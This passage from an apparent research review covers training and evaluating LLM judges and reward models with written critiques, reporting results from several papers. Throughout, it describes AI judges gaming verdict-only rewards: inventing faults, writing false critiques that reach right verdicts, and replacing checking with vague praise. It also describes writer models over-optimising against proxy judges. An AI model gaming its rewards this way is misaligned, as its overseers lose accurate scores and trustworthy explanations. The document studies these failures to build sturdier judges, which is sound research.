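The scoring head may also make little use of the critique. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, rebuilt CLoud, an earlier judge of this type, and sampled several critiques of the same answers. The critiques varied a lot between runs but the scores hardly did, so using eight runs instead of one raised CLoud's average result only from 68.5 to 68.8. This suggests that the scores probably depend mostly on the answers themselves.

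Yu and colleagues report that Critic-RM's critiques helped correct faulty reasoning, raising accuracy by 2.5–3.2%. But *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these critiques as mainly a by-product of the score rather than advice for improving an answer.

### Rewarding right verdicts

The methods so far train on judgments fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own, and a rule gives each one a reward. The common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of K judgments of the same item and compares their rewards. In simplified form, the advantage of judgment k and the loss are

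A(k) = R(k) − average reward of the group

L = −(1/K) × sum over k of A(k) × log p(judgment k | x)

Suppose the judge reviews the even-integer solution four times. One review ends in "2" and gets a reward of 1, while the others approve everything and get 0. The average is 0.25, so the advantages are 0.75 for that review and −0.25 for each of the others. Training makes every token of the rewarded review more likely and every token of the others less likely. If the four verdicts are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that item.

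Yang and colleagues used this reward, 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, to continue training the judge that had learned from the 4,500 critiques. Training on 40,700 human-labelled solutions raised its F1 from 54.1 to 67.1, and training instead on 14,200 automatically labelled solutions raised it to 63.5. GPT-4o scored 58.2 on the same tests. To label a solution automatically, they cut it off after each step and had a model finish it several times. They marked a step as the first error if most attempts continuing from earlier steps succeeded and none continuing from that step or later did. This method requires a known final answer but no human marking.

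A good reasoning model can do nearly as well as DeepCritic without being trained as a judge. A model of the same size that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.4. Some of DeepCritic's gain from reinforcement learning may therefore come from a general ability to check mathematics rather than a skill specific to judging.

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek applied a similar reward to general questions. In their method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, the judge first writes principles, or criteria that matter for the question. It then uses them to critique the answers and score each one from 1 to 10. In an early experiment, Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons was 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict. The last figure may be too high, because principles selected this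 way can hint at the right verdict.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on the judge's own attempts. Liu and colleagues discard attempts with wrong verdicts and questions that the judge always gets right. If the judge can't reach the right verdict alone, they may tell it which answer is best and have it rewrite the judgment. But the judge sometimes takes shortcuts in critiques written with this hint, especially on reasoning questions.

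In the reinforcement-learning stage, the reward is

R = +1 if the best answer gets a strictly higher score than every other answer, and −1 otherwise

When the judge scores several answers, a tie for first place earns −1, so the reward trains the judge to separate the best answer from its closest rival. It doesn't train the judge to get the size of that gap right, since 8 against 7 earns as much as 8 against 2, and the order of the remaining answers doesn't affect the reward. When the judge scores a single answer, its score must exactly match the known one, so missing by one point earns the same reward as missing by nine.

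The average score over four benchmarks was 68.8 after the first stage and 69.9 after the second. Reinforcement learning without the first stage's filtered critiques raised the average from 66.1 to 68.7, which is much of the gain from the two stages together.

Liu and colleagues also had the judge score the same answers repeatedly and added up the scores. Over 32 runs, the total can range from 32 to 320, and different runs may use different principles. The benchmark average rose from 67.9 with one sampled run to 71.0 with 32. It reached 72.8 when another model picked the half of the runs most likely to be right. They trained that model to predict whether a run's verdict was correct, so it doesn't directly check the critique either.

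### When the verdict is right and the critique is wrong

Self-Principled Critique Tuning and DeepCritic reward a judgment only for its verdict. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* also sorts its critique pairs only by verdict. A false critique that reaches the right verdict therefore counts as a good example.

This happened in the even-integer example. The judge objected that the claim that y − 2 and y + 2 are both divisible by 4 was too strong, because y only has to be even. The claim is true. Since x is even, 4x is a multiple of 8, so y² = 4x + 12 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8. That makes y even but not a multiple of 4, so y − 2 and y + 2 are both divisible by 4. The real fault in the step is that it never uses the fact that x is even to justify the claim. Yang and colleagues present this critique as an example of careful deliberation, and it would earn full marks under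 their reward.

The problem is worse in pairwise comparison, where a guess is right half the time. Suppose a judge finds the real difference between two answers in half of the pairs and always judges those correctly, but guesses on the rest. It will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its rewarded judgments will be guesses.

Rewarding a judge only for its verdicts lowers rationale consistency, the share of human reasons that the judge recovers. To find out why, Wang, Liu and colleagues sorted a judge's reasons by type. The share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% before training to 62% after training on verdicts alone. The judge also replaced specific evidence with vague remarks, such as that the code contained a logical error. Careful checking is hard and barely changed the reward, so the judge stopped doing it. Its verdicts were still about as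 accurate as those of a judge also rewarded for its reasons.

A high score on RewardBench, a widely used test of verdicts, didn't guarantee useful critiques. Zhang and colleagues had three models revise their answers using critiques from the team's own CompassJudger-2 and from a rival judge of the same size, RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 88.2 on RewardBench. The rival's critiques lowered the quality of the revised answers in six of nine comparisons, while CompassJudger-2's critiques raised it in all nine.

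But this doesn't show that verdict-only training caused the problem. CompassJudger-2 also learned from critiques selected by their verdicts, and its critiques helped. The rival was a weaker judge on other tests, scoring 40 on JudgeBench against CompassJudger-2's 63. It had also become much worse at following instructions, scoring 44 on a standard test where the model it was built from scored 73. Zhang and colleagues mixed ordinary instruction data into CompassJudger-2's training, which may have protected it from a similar loss.

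DeepCritic's critiques also helped models revise their solutions. With them, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 74.0% to 77.2%, and Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 77.0% to 82.0%. The models revised only the solutions that the judge had rejected, so some of this gain may come from better verdicts. A judge rewarded only for its verdicts can still write good critiques, but the reward doesn't ensure that it will.

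### Rewarding the critique itself

The obvious remedy is to include the critique in the reward, which requires something that can grade critiques. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a second judge for this purpose. Their first judge, the verifier, reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, its original reward was

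R(score) = 1 − |s′ − s|

Unlike the all-or-nothing reward in Self-Principled Critique Tuning, this gives partial credit for a near miss. But Shao and colleagues saw that the verifier could invent a fault in a flawed proof, give the right score and collect the full reward. They had mathematicians grade the verifier's critiques and used the grades to train a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward is

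R = R(format) × R(score) × R(meta)

R(format) is 1 if the judgment follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. R(meta) is the meta-verifier's grade for the critique. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5. A verifier that gave it 0.5 because of an invented fault used to earn 1 × 1 = 1. If the meta-verifier catches the invented fault and grades the critique 0, the verifier now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Because the terms are multiplied, a good critique can't make up for an inaccurate score, nor can an accurate score make up for a bad critique.

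The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the scores stayed equally accurate, so a test of the scores alone would have missed the improvement. However, the meta-verifier both measured this quality and helped set the verifier's reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly. The meta-verifier also checks mainly the faults that the verifier reports. If a proof has two fatal errors, a critique that explains only one can still justify a score of 0.

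Shao and colleagues then used the two judges to label new proofs. The verifier reviewed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported fault. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques giving that score, and full marks if no review found a real fault. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

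#### Matching human reasons

For ordinary questions, human critiques can show what a good judge should notice. Wang, Liu and colleagues reward a judge for listing the same reasons as human reviewers, with the most important first. For each reason that matches a human one, they calculate what share of the judge's reasons, up to and including that one, have matched. They add these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If its third and fourth match instead, the score is (1/3 + 2/4)/4, or 0.21. If the judge's verdict is wrong, they set the score to zero.

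When the reward left out the verdict, the judge wrote good reasons but gave verdicts that contradicted them. A 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 82.9% on two benchmarks when the reward counted both reasons and verdicts, compared with 76.8% when it counted only verdicts. Rationale consistency improved on HelpSteer3-Atomic, which resembles the training data, but rose by only 0.01 on creative writing.

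This method needs a human critique for every training example. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* proposes learning from the available critiques how to reward judgments that have none. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, take this further. From 12,000 human critiques, they train one model to list the key points that a critique of a given pair should cover and another to label each point as matched, missing or misstated. With m, u and e as the numbers of points under each label, the quality of the critique is

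q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a critique covers three of five key points, misses one and misstates one, q is 6/(6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. The reward is 1 + λq for a right verdict, where λ sets how much the critique counts. A wrong verdict gets 0 and an unreadable judgment gets −1. The formula doesn't penalize invented objections that are unrelated to the key points. The meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* checks for such inventions but is weaker at catching omissions.

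EnGRICH also gives the judge another try when every verdict in a group is wrong, since the judge normally learns nothing from such a group. It shows the judge the points that one of its critiques missed or misstated, without revealing the right verdict. If the new verdict is right, the new judgment replaces the old one in the group.

Li, Wang and colleagues trained two models with several methods and averaged the accuracy of the models' verdicts over seven benchmarks. All the methods drew on the same 60,000 pairs, but those that need a human critique for every example could use only 12,000 of them.

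| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rewarding rationale consistency | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Rewarding similarity to human critiques | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitating human critiques made the smaller model slightly worse. The two earlier ways of rewarding critiques gave roughly the same accuracy as rewarding verdicts alone, though the one based on rationale consistency had only a fifth of the data. EnGRICH was about three points better than any other method. It also improved the critiques, which GPT-5.5 assessed by comparing them with human ones. Under the full method, 17% of Gemma's correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique, compared with 26% when Li, Wang and colleagues stopped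 rewarding critiques but kept the rest of the method.

Better critiques may matter even to a developer who uses only the verdicts. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Align* that how closely a judge's reasons match trusted ones helps predict the quality of a model trained with that judge, even after accounting for the accuracy of its verdicts. Li, Wang and colleagues also used their judges to train a small chatbot. Its score on a set of difficult prompts rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the verdict-only judge and to 21.4 with the EnGRICH judge.

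#### Rewards without human critiques

Another approach is to reward a critique for the revision it produces. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* does this for code, where running the revised program shows whether it works. For writing that no program can check, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards. The first grades the critique alone for qualities such as being specific and faithful to the answer. The second gives 1, 0.5 or 0 depending only on whether the revised answer is better than, equal to or worse than the original. But a writer might improve the answer without using the critique, so the third grades the critique and revision together, based on whether the critique named a real weakness and whether the revision fixed it.

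*ConsistRM* (2026) needs neither human critiques nor revisions. It has the judge write several critiques of the same answers and rewards those that resemble the others. Rewarding the least similar critiques made the judge worse, which suggests agreement is a useful sign of quality. But if a judge misreads an answer in the same way every time, its critiques will agree and still earn the reward. Rewarding confident wording instead of similarity failed because the judge became more certain of its mistakes and its critiques became more alike.

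## Whether training on critiques sharpens the scores

A judge trained on critiques usually agrees with people more than the model it started as, but the improvement may come from the scores attached to the critiques, or simply from the extra examples. To isolate the effect of the written critiques, an experiment must change them while keeping the answers and scores the same.

A judge trained on critiques normally writes one before each score. If its scores improve, the reason may be what it learned in training, or that writing the critique lets it work through the answer first.

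### Scores and critiques in CritiqueLLM

Ke and colleagues trained CritiqueLLM, a judge with 6 billion parameters, on their Eval-Instruct data, which includes critiques that GPT-4 wrote with access to a reference answer. They also trained a version on the same data without the critiques. The table gives each judge's text-level Pearson correlation with human scores on AlignBench. JudgeLM and AUTO-J are rival judges trained on data obtained by prompting GPT-4 directly.

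| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B, CritiqueLLM's starting model | 0.223 | 0.159 |
| AUTO-J-Bilingual-6B | Not supported | 0.044 |
| JudgeLM-13B | 0.450 | 0.170 |
| CritiqueLLM trained without critiques | 0.509 | 0.332 |
| CritiqueLLM | 0.555 | 0.366 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.523 |

The critiques helped in both columns, but the scores did most of the work. Without a reference, the full training raised the correlation by 0.207, and training on scores alone achieved 0.173 of that, or about five-sixths. The proportion is almost the same with a reference. In pairwise comparison without a reference, the starting model agreed with people 24.8% of the time, the version trained on verdicts alone 51.6%, and the full version 58.8%. (These figures are low partly because a verdict counted only if the judge gave it in both orders.)

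Those scores were unusually good because GPT-4 had a checked reference to consult when it graded the answers. The reference may therefore have helped the judge mainly by improving the scores, whatever its effect on the critiques.

Ke and colleagues claimed that uninformative critiques make a judge's scores coarse. Testing this requires training the same model on ordinary GPT-4 critiques and comparing the scores. They trained such a model but compared its critiques, not its scores, with CritiqueLLM's. In 100 pairwise comparisons, GPT-4 decided which critique was more correct, helpful and informative, and people checked its decisions. CritiqueLLM's critiques did better overall. Ke and colleagues don't report how well the other model's scores agreed with people's, so they didn't test whether better critiques lead to finer scores.

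The rival judges are a poor substitute for that comparison because they started from different models and were trained on different questions. On AlignBench's pairwise task without a reference, CritiqueLLM beat AUTO-J by 58.8% to 26.0%. On a test set from AUTO-J's developers, it led by only 50.9% to 49.4%. Ke and colleagues had modelled their training tasks mainly on AlignBench, so familiarity may explain much of the first gap. But CritiqueLLM's training clearly carried over to new questions too, since it won by 50.7% to 27.6% on LLMEval, a benchmark unlike its training data, where GPT-4 scored 51.0%.

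When scores were averaged for each system and the judges had a reference answer, CritiqueLLM and GPT-4 both had a system-level correlation of 0.995. But on single answers without a reference, CritiqueLLM ordered about 66% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties (a Kendall correlation of 0.319), compared with 72% for GPT-4.

A model trained to judge answers can apparently learn to write critiques nearly as useful as GPT-4's and still be well behind GPT-4 at scoring single answers. When ChatGPT revised its answers using critiques from CritiqueLLM, one such model, the average score GPT-4 gave them rose from 6.385 to 6.530. GPT-4's own critiques raised it to 6.545, while ChatGPT's critiques of its own answers lowered it to 6.300.

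Ke and colleagues compare the critiques' effect to that of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. If the comparison holds, the benefit comes at least partly from writing the critique while judging. The *PRIMEAPE* results suggest that asking for a rationale isn't enough, since it changed general judges' average agreement by only about 1.5 points, up or down. A small judge may first have to learn what a useful critique looks like. Sampling five critiques and combining their verdicts raised CritiqueLLM's correlation without a reference from 0.366 to 0.384, about half the gain from training with critiques.

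### Reward models that read critiques

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which humans had labeled the better answer. A separate language model wrote a critique of each answer, and the reward model read the answer and critique together before scoring the answer. The control was a reward model trained on the same pairs and labels without critiques.

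Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised average accuracy on the RewardBench test by 16 percentage points for a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and by 14 points for one built on a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Critiques from the weakest critic, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, made the smaller reward model worse. The labels were the same throughout, so the quality of the critiques must have caused the difference. In an early trial, a small number of human critiques did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo's.

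Ye and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that one pair with good critiques is worth about 40 pairs without them. They base this on 5,000 pairs with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, which gave better accuracy than 200,000 pairs without critiques. With critiques from Cohere's Command R+, 5,000 pairs gave about the same accuracy as 90,000 without, a ratio of 18 to 1.

This rate depends heavily on how little data there was. With 5,000 pairs, the reward models often did worse than chance on ordinary chat questions, while 10,000 pairs brought accuracy there to about 91%. The critiques were therefore being compared against a reward model that had barely learned its task. The advantage of Command R+'s critiques shrank as the number of pairs grew and had almost disappeared by 200,000, although some benefit remained on the harder questions. The benefit also depended on the starting model. When Ye and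 colleagues built on Command R, which had already learned from a large amount of preference data, even GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy on only one of the five test sets and lowered it on the other four.

Another problem with attributing this to training is that the reward model was also given critiques of the test answers, written by the same critic. The version with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques therefore had GPT-4 Turbo's assessment of every answer it scored. Such assessments are useful, but a developer who wants a cheap judge would have to pay for the stronger model's critique each time.

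To check whether the critic's opinion could fully explain their results, Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to score the answers itself from 0 to 10. It scored the right answer higher in only 7% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs, mostly because it gave both answers the same score, which counted as wrong. When it wrote a critique before each score, the figure rose to 37%.

That is one of the few direct observations of critiques breaking ties, and it involved no training. It doesn't show that the new distinctions were reliable. Guessing on every pair would have got 50% right, so unless many ties remained, the judge was still doing no better than chance. The two answers in each pair also aren't close in quality, even when the difference is hard to see. In the coding questions, for instance, one program works and the other has a bug.

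### Expert feedback and bare scores

A judge can do well on a fixed test and still fail when another model learns from its scores through reinforcement learning. That model may find answers that the judge overrates, so the scores keep rising while the quality of the answers falls. Ye and Benton tested whether written feedback makes a judge more resistant to this over-optimisation.

Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and another copy of Qwen3-8B graded them as the proxy reward model. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert, who wouldn't have time to grade every story. For each story it saw, Claude wrote a detailed critique, deliberated about the score and gave a number from 0 to 100. Its instructions were to make even one- or two-point differences meaningful, but its scores for the same story varied by more than that between readings.

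To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained the writer directly on the expert's scores. After roughly 100,000 graded stories, the expert's average score rose by 39 points. They express every other result as a share of this gain, so a method that raised the average by 31 points would recover about 80% of it. An untrained proxy with the expert's prompt recovered only 8%, even though they stopped training as soon as the expert's scores began to fall.

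They then fine-tuned the proxy on the expert's gradings, trained the writer against it for several hundred steps, collected gradings of the writer's new stories, and repeated the cycle.

| What the proxy learned from | Stories graded at first | Added each round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradings | 20,000 | 10,000 | Recovered the whole gap |
| Full gradings | 9,000 | 4,500 | Recovered about 80% |
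| Full gradings | 3,000 | 1,500 | Recovered about 80% |
| Its own gradings, written after seeing the expert's | 3,000 | 1,500 | Recovered about 80% |
| Its own gradings, written after seeing only the expert's feedback | 3,000 | 1,500 | Recovered about 80% |
| Scores alone | 20,000 | 10,000 | Over-optimised within 200 steps in every round |

The fourth and fifth rows use context distillation. The proxy read a story along with the expert's comments and wrote its own grading. Ye and Benton discarded any grading that mentioned the comments and trained the proxy to produce the rest from the story alone. Eval-Instruct similarly grades with a reference and then hides it. In the fifth row, the proxy did as well without seeing the expert's score as it had when it saw it, so the score seems to have added little to the comments.

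Neither accurate scores nor a large amount of data is enough to explain the success of the written gradings. The scores-only proxy in the last row had the expert's scores and almost seven times as many graded stories as the smallest successful runs, but it still wasn't robust.

But the scores-only proxy also used a scoring head to produce a number directly from the story, while the others wrote out a grading first. Its weakness could therefore come from not being trained on critiques or from having no chance to reason before scoring. Ye and Benton didn't test a proxy that wrote its own critiques but learned only from the expert's scores, for example through reinforcement learning with a reward for matching them. Such a proxy would separate the two explanations.

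#### Agreement before and after optimisation

Ye and Benton also measured how well each proxy agreed with the expert. For several stories written to the same prompt, they calculated the correlation between the proxy's advantages (scores minus the group's average) and the expert's. Under some simplifying assumptions, the change in the expert's average score after one small training step is

ΔJ ≈ η × average of (expert's score × proxy's advantage)

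where η sets the size of the step. If the proxy gives positive advantages to stories the expert likes and negative ones to stories it dislikes, the average is positive and training should improve the stories. The formula suggests that any positive correlation is enough.

In practice, the formula usually predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling, perhaps because it assumes small, steady changes, while a story can suddenly become incoherent or far too long. The measure still has some use, since among proxies made in the same way, those with higher initial agreement usually led to better stories.

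Each round of fine-tuning on fresh scores sharply raised the scores-only proxy's agreement with the expert on the writer's current stories, but a few hundred steps later that agreement had collapsed. Testing the proxy only right after fine-tuning would have missed the collapse and made it look like a well-aligned judge.

The choice of stories to grade also affected robustness. Ye and Benton took proxies from three successive rounds and used each to train a new writer from the beginning. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained writer's stories, but only the second and third recovered the whole gap, because the first had not been trained on any stories written to please a judge. Some of the benefit of repeated feedback therefore comes from which stories are graded, regardless of how they are graded.

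#### The danger of too few examples

Fine-tuning on a small number of full gradings made the proxy agree with the expert less than prompting alone did. Agreement recovered and then exceeded its original level with more examples and more passes through them. Ye and Benton recommend starting with thousands of gradings, possibly as many as 10,000. The early drop may be another effect of the imbalance between critique and verdict in the training loss, because the proxy could pick up the expert's writing style before learning to judge like the expert.

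This is evidence that a few dozen critiques aren't enough to fine-tune a good judge, but putting a few examples in the prompt isn't a full substitute for fine-tuning. Ye and Benton had the expert model turn ten gradings into a rubric for the proxy. After several rounds, this recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert gradings. They used most of those gradings to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation.

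In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety research and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert. Fine-tuning on 3,000 full gradings, with 1,500 more each round, recovered the whole gap. The prompted proxy recovered 39%, and rubrics did no better, so a stronger model gained less from instructions but still gained from training. Ye and Benton didn't try a scores-only proxy here, so the comparison between feedback and scores comes from one task, with one or two runs of each method. The model that supplied the feedback also graded the final writing, so if the writer had learned to exploit Opus 4.1's tastes, that would have counted as success.

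### A judge trained on a few hundred ratings

Bare scores did much better in a project that measured agreement on a fixed test. Its data come from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the dataset of rated critiques that Cooper and colleagues introduced. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 LMCA contained 1,461 critiques of 560 position texts, with 2,140 expert ratings. The judge is meant to grade these critiques, not imitate them as examples of good judgment, and few come with an explanation of the expert's rating.

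One position text is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, since the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9 and called it "excellent". Another critique begins with the same sentence but places the hidden "ought" in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true means accepting her moral beliefs. The experts rated that critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

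Experts rate how central the criticised point is, how strongly the critique attacks it, whether the critique's claims are correct, how clear it is, how much of it is irrelevant, and whether it sticks to one issue. They also give the overall rating used here. Rating even a short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, but writing out the reasoning that a judge should imitate would take much longer.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes a judge trained on the ratings alone. The researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B for a single digit from 0 to 9 and used its expected score. They trained it with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

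#### The Gaussian target

The judge could have been trained to make its expected score match the expert's rating, but many sets of probabilities have the same average. If the expert's rating is 4.5, a judge could meet that target by giving 0 and 9 a probability of one half each, which would mean the critique was equally likely to be worthless or perfect.

The researchers instead gave the judge a target probability for every digit, using a bell curve centred on the expert's rating:

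q(k) = exp(−(k − t)² / 2σ²) / sum of the same expression over all ten digits

Here t is the expert's rating on the digit scale and σ is the width of the curve. If t is 3 and σ is 1, the target gives about 40% to 3, 24% each to 2 and 4, 5% each to 1 and 5, and almost nothing to the rest. The loss is the cross-entropy

L = −sum over k of q(k) × log p(k)

where p(k) is the judge's probability for digit k. The loss is lowest when the judge's probabilities match the bell curve. Guessing 4 when the expert's rating was 3 costs much less than guessing 9, which makes sense because the expert might easily have said 4.

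Unlike CompassJudger-2's margin loss, this target preserves the neighbouring digits' probabilities, so the expected score can distinguish a 3.2 from a 3.6.

#### Results on unseen critiques

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways. The trained judge had a lower weighted ranking error than its starting model on all five test sets. On average, it closed about half the gap between the starting model and Claude Opus 4.8, and it often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models reasoned in writing and gave three ratings per critique, while the trained judge produced one digit with no written reasoning.

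These runs made three passes through the training data, which turned out to be too few. On one split, the researchers trained for twelve passes and held back a quarter of the training positions for validation.

| Judge | Training critiques | Error in English | Error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| After three passes | 343 | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| After twelve passes | 262 | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

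The last judge cut the English error by just over half, although it was trained on fewer critiques than the one before, so more data can't explain the improvement. No written explanations were involved either. Writing out its reasoning helped the starting model much less. In a separate small test, its error was 0.1082 when it gave only a single digit and 0.0997 when it reasoned in full. Reasoning lowered Opus 4.8's error from 0.0651 to 0.0501. Cooper and colleagues had earlier found that switching on a model's extended reasoning made little difference to how well it ranked critiques and sometimes made the ranking worse.

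A few hundred scores were enough for the LMCA judge, while a small number of full gradings harmed Ye and Benton's proxy. The two tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the LMCA judge had to learn only one digit per example, rather than imitate hundreds of words of someone else's prose. The result for twelve passes comes from a single split and needs repeating on the other four.

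#### Better at rejecting junk

Most of the improvement was in scoring critiques that the experts considered almost worthless. One test set had 100 critiques that experts rated 0.1 or less. Before training, the model gave the 58 model-written critiques an average of 0.72 and the 42 human-written ones an average of 0.62. It rated 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none that high.

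This was a serious fault, but a judge can correct it without learning to grade finely. Weighted ranking error counts large mistakes most, so a judge could halve its error by learning to reject junk critiques and still be unable to rank the good ones.

The judge might also have learned a shortcut. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and that the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. A judge that recognised a model's style and marked it down would do well on this test without following any argument. The team also picked some of the model-written critiques because other judges had overrated them or disagreed about them, which somewhat exaggerates the starting model's fault.

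To test for shortcuts, the researchers reworded the critiques and translated them into Mandarin. The trained judge kept its advantage on the reworded critiques and rated them almost the same as the originals. But rewording hardly changed the starting model's ratings either, so particular phrases probably weren't why it overrated junk critiques. After three training passes, the Mandarin results were mixed, and the trained judge did worse than the starting model on two of the five splits. When the researchers retrained it on one split for twelve passes, the difference between the languages nearly disappeared.

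These tests make it unlikely that the judge had memorised the wording of good and bad critiques, but they can't rule out cues that survive rewording and translation. Length is one such cue, since a long critique usually stays long in another language. Comparing critiques of similar length by the same kind of author would be a stricter test, though LMCA may have too few suitable pairs. Pairs like the two objections to Aunt Dahlia's argument would be ideal, because they differ in almost nothing except their reasoning.

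Nobody has trained a model against the LMCA judge. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major problem if someone does, and Ye and Benton's results support this expectation. Like the scores-only proxy that failed within 200 steps, the judge learned only from numbers and gives its score without written reasoning.

### How close general judges are to the experts

A fine-tuned judge is worth building only if it does something a prompted one can't do as well or as cheaply. General judges have been improving fast on LMCA, which makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Two smaller tests, of logical consistency and decision theory, make up 20% each. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index in August 2026, at 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, and found that scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

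The index doesn't give Opus 5's LMCA score directly, but the other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so the LMCA score must be at least (73.6 − 40)/0.6, or 56. According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the Pearson correlation with the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100, so the estimated ceiling of 0.85 corresponds to a score of 85. A correlation of 0.85 would account for 0.85², or 72%, of the variation in the ratings. Under this estimate, no judge could predict the remaining 28%.

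Cooper and colleagues say that the best models are still well below this ceiling but may start to reach it around August 2027. In the 2025 version of the dataset, the experts' ratings were clearly closer to one another than any model's ratings were to theirs. On 209 critiques that two experts rated, the second expert's ratings differed from the first's by 0.139 on a measure combining all the rating scales, while GPT-5's differed from the first's by 0.208.

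Near the ceiling, a better score is hard to interpret. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques, so a judge trained on LMCA may raise its score by learning her particular standards. That might be what a developer wants from a judge that stands in for one expert, but it wouldn't show that the judge could tell which of two arguments of similar quality is better in a way other experts would recognise.

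### Finer scores and more robust scores

None of these four projects tested whether training on critiques reduces the smallest difference in quality that a judge can detect. CritiqueLLM came closest, because removing the critiques lowered its agreement with people on single answers. But the loss was small, and a correlation across answers of every quality can't show whether the judge got worse at telling similar answers apart. The LMCA judge had no written explanations to learn from and still improved a great deal, though mainly on the easy distinctions. On present evidence, training on good scores is enough to make a judge rank better, and critiques may add something.

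The case for critiques is stronger for robustness than for fine grading, since the proxies that learned from Opus 4.1's written feedback withstood far more training than the one that learned from its scores. But this result comes from short stories alone, and the robust proxies also wrote before scoring. The reward models that read GPT-4 Turbo's critiques don't provide evidence on either question, because their test pairs weren't sorted by how close the answers were and nobody trained a model against them.

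One experiment could address both questions by training four judges from the same model, answers and expert scores. The first would learn to give the score directly, and the second would learn to score after writing its own critique. Comparing them would show what writing a critique contributes. The other two would learn to imitate written critiques, one from vague critiques and one from informative ones, to show whether it matters that the critiques identify real faults. Each judge would then rank pairs of answers that several experts had agreed differed slightly in quality, and provide the reward for a few hundred steps of another model's training.

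## Checking a fine-tuned judge before relying on it

Developers usually test a new judge on examples held back from its training data. These contain the same kinds of question, answered by the same models, and the answers weren't tailored to the judge. In use, the questions and models change, and a model trained on the judge's scores may learn to tailor its answers to the judge. High agreement with experts on held-back examples is therefore necessary, but not enough to show that the judge is reliable in use.

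### New questions and newer models

Singh and colleagues measured how a judge's accuracy falls as the models it grades improve. They took olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers and collected solutions from two groups of models. The older models, such as Gemma 2 9B, solved 17–26% of the problems, while the newer ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42–50%. Each test item paired a right and a wrong solution from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by preferring one model's style. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the right solution both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

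Three models were fine-tuned on judgments written by GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of pairs they judged correctly after direct preference optimisation, when tested on problems that were not in the training data.

| Judge's training | Solutions tested | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older models' | 30.8 | 33.8 | 40.8 |
| None | Newer models' | 27.8 | 29.1 | 38.0 |
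| Older solutions | Older models' | 39.4 | 56.4 | 68.6 |
| Older solutions | Newer models' | 33.9 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
| Older solutions, then newer ones | Newer models' | 37.2 | 54.8 | 66.1 |
| Newer solutions only | Newer models' | 40.9 | 59.2 | 69.7 |

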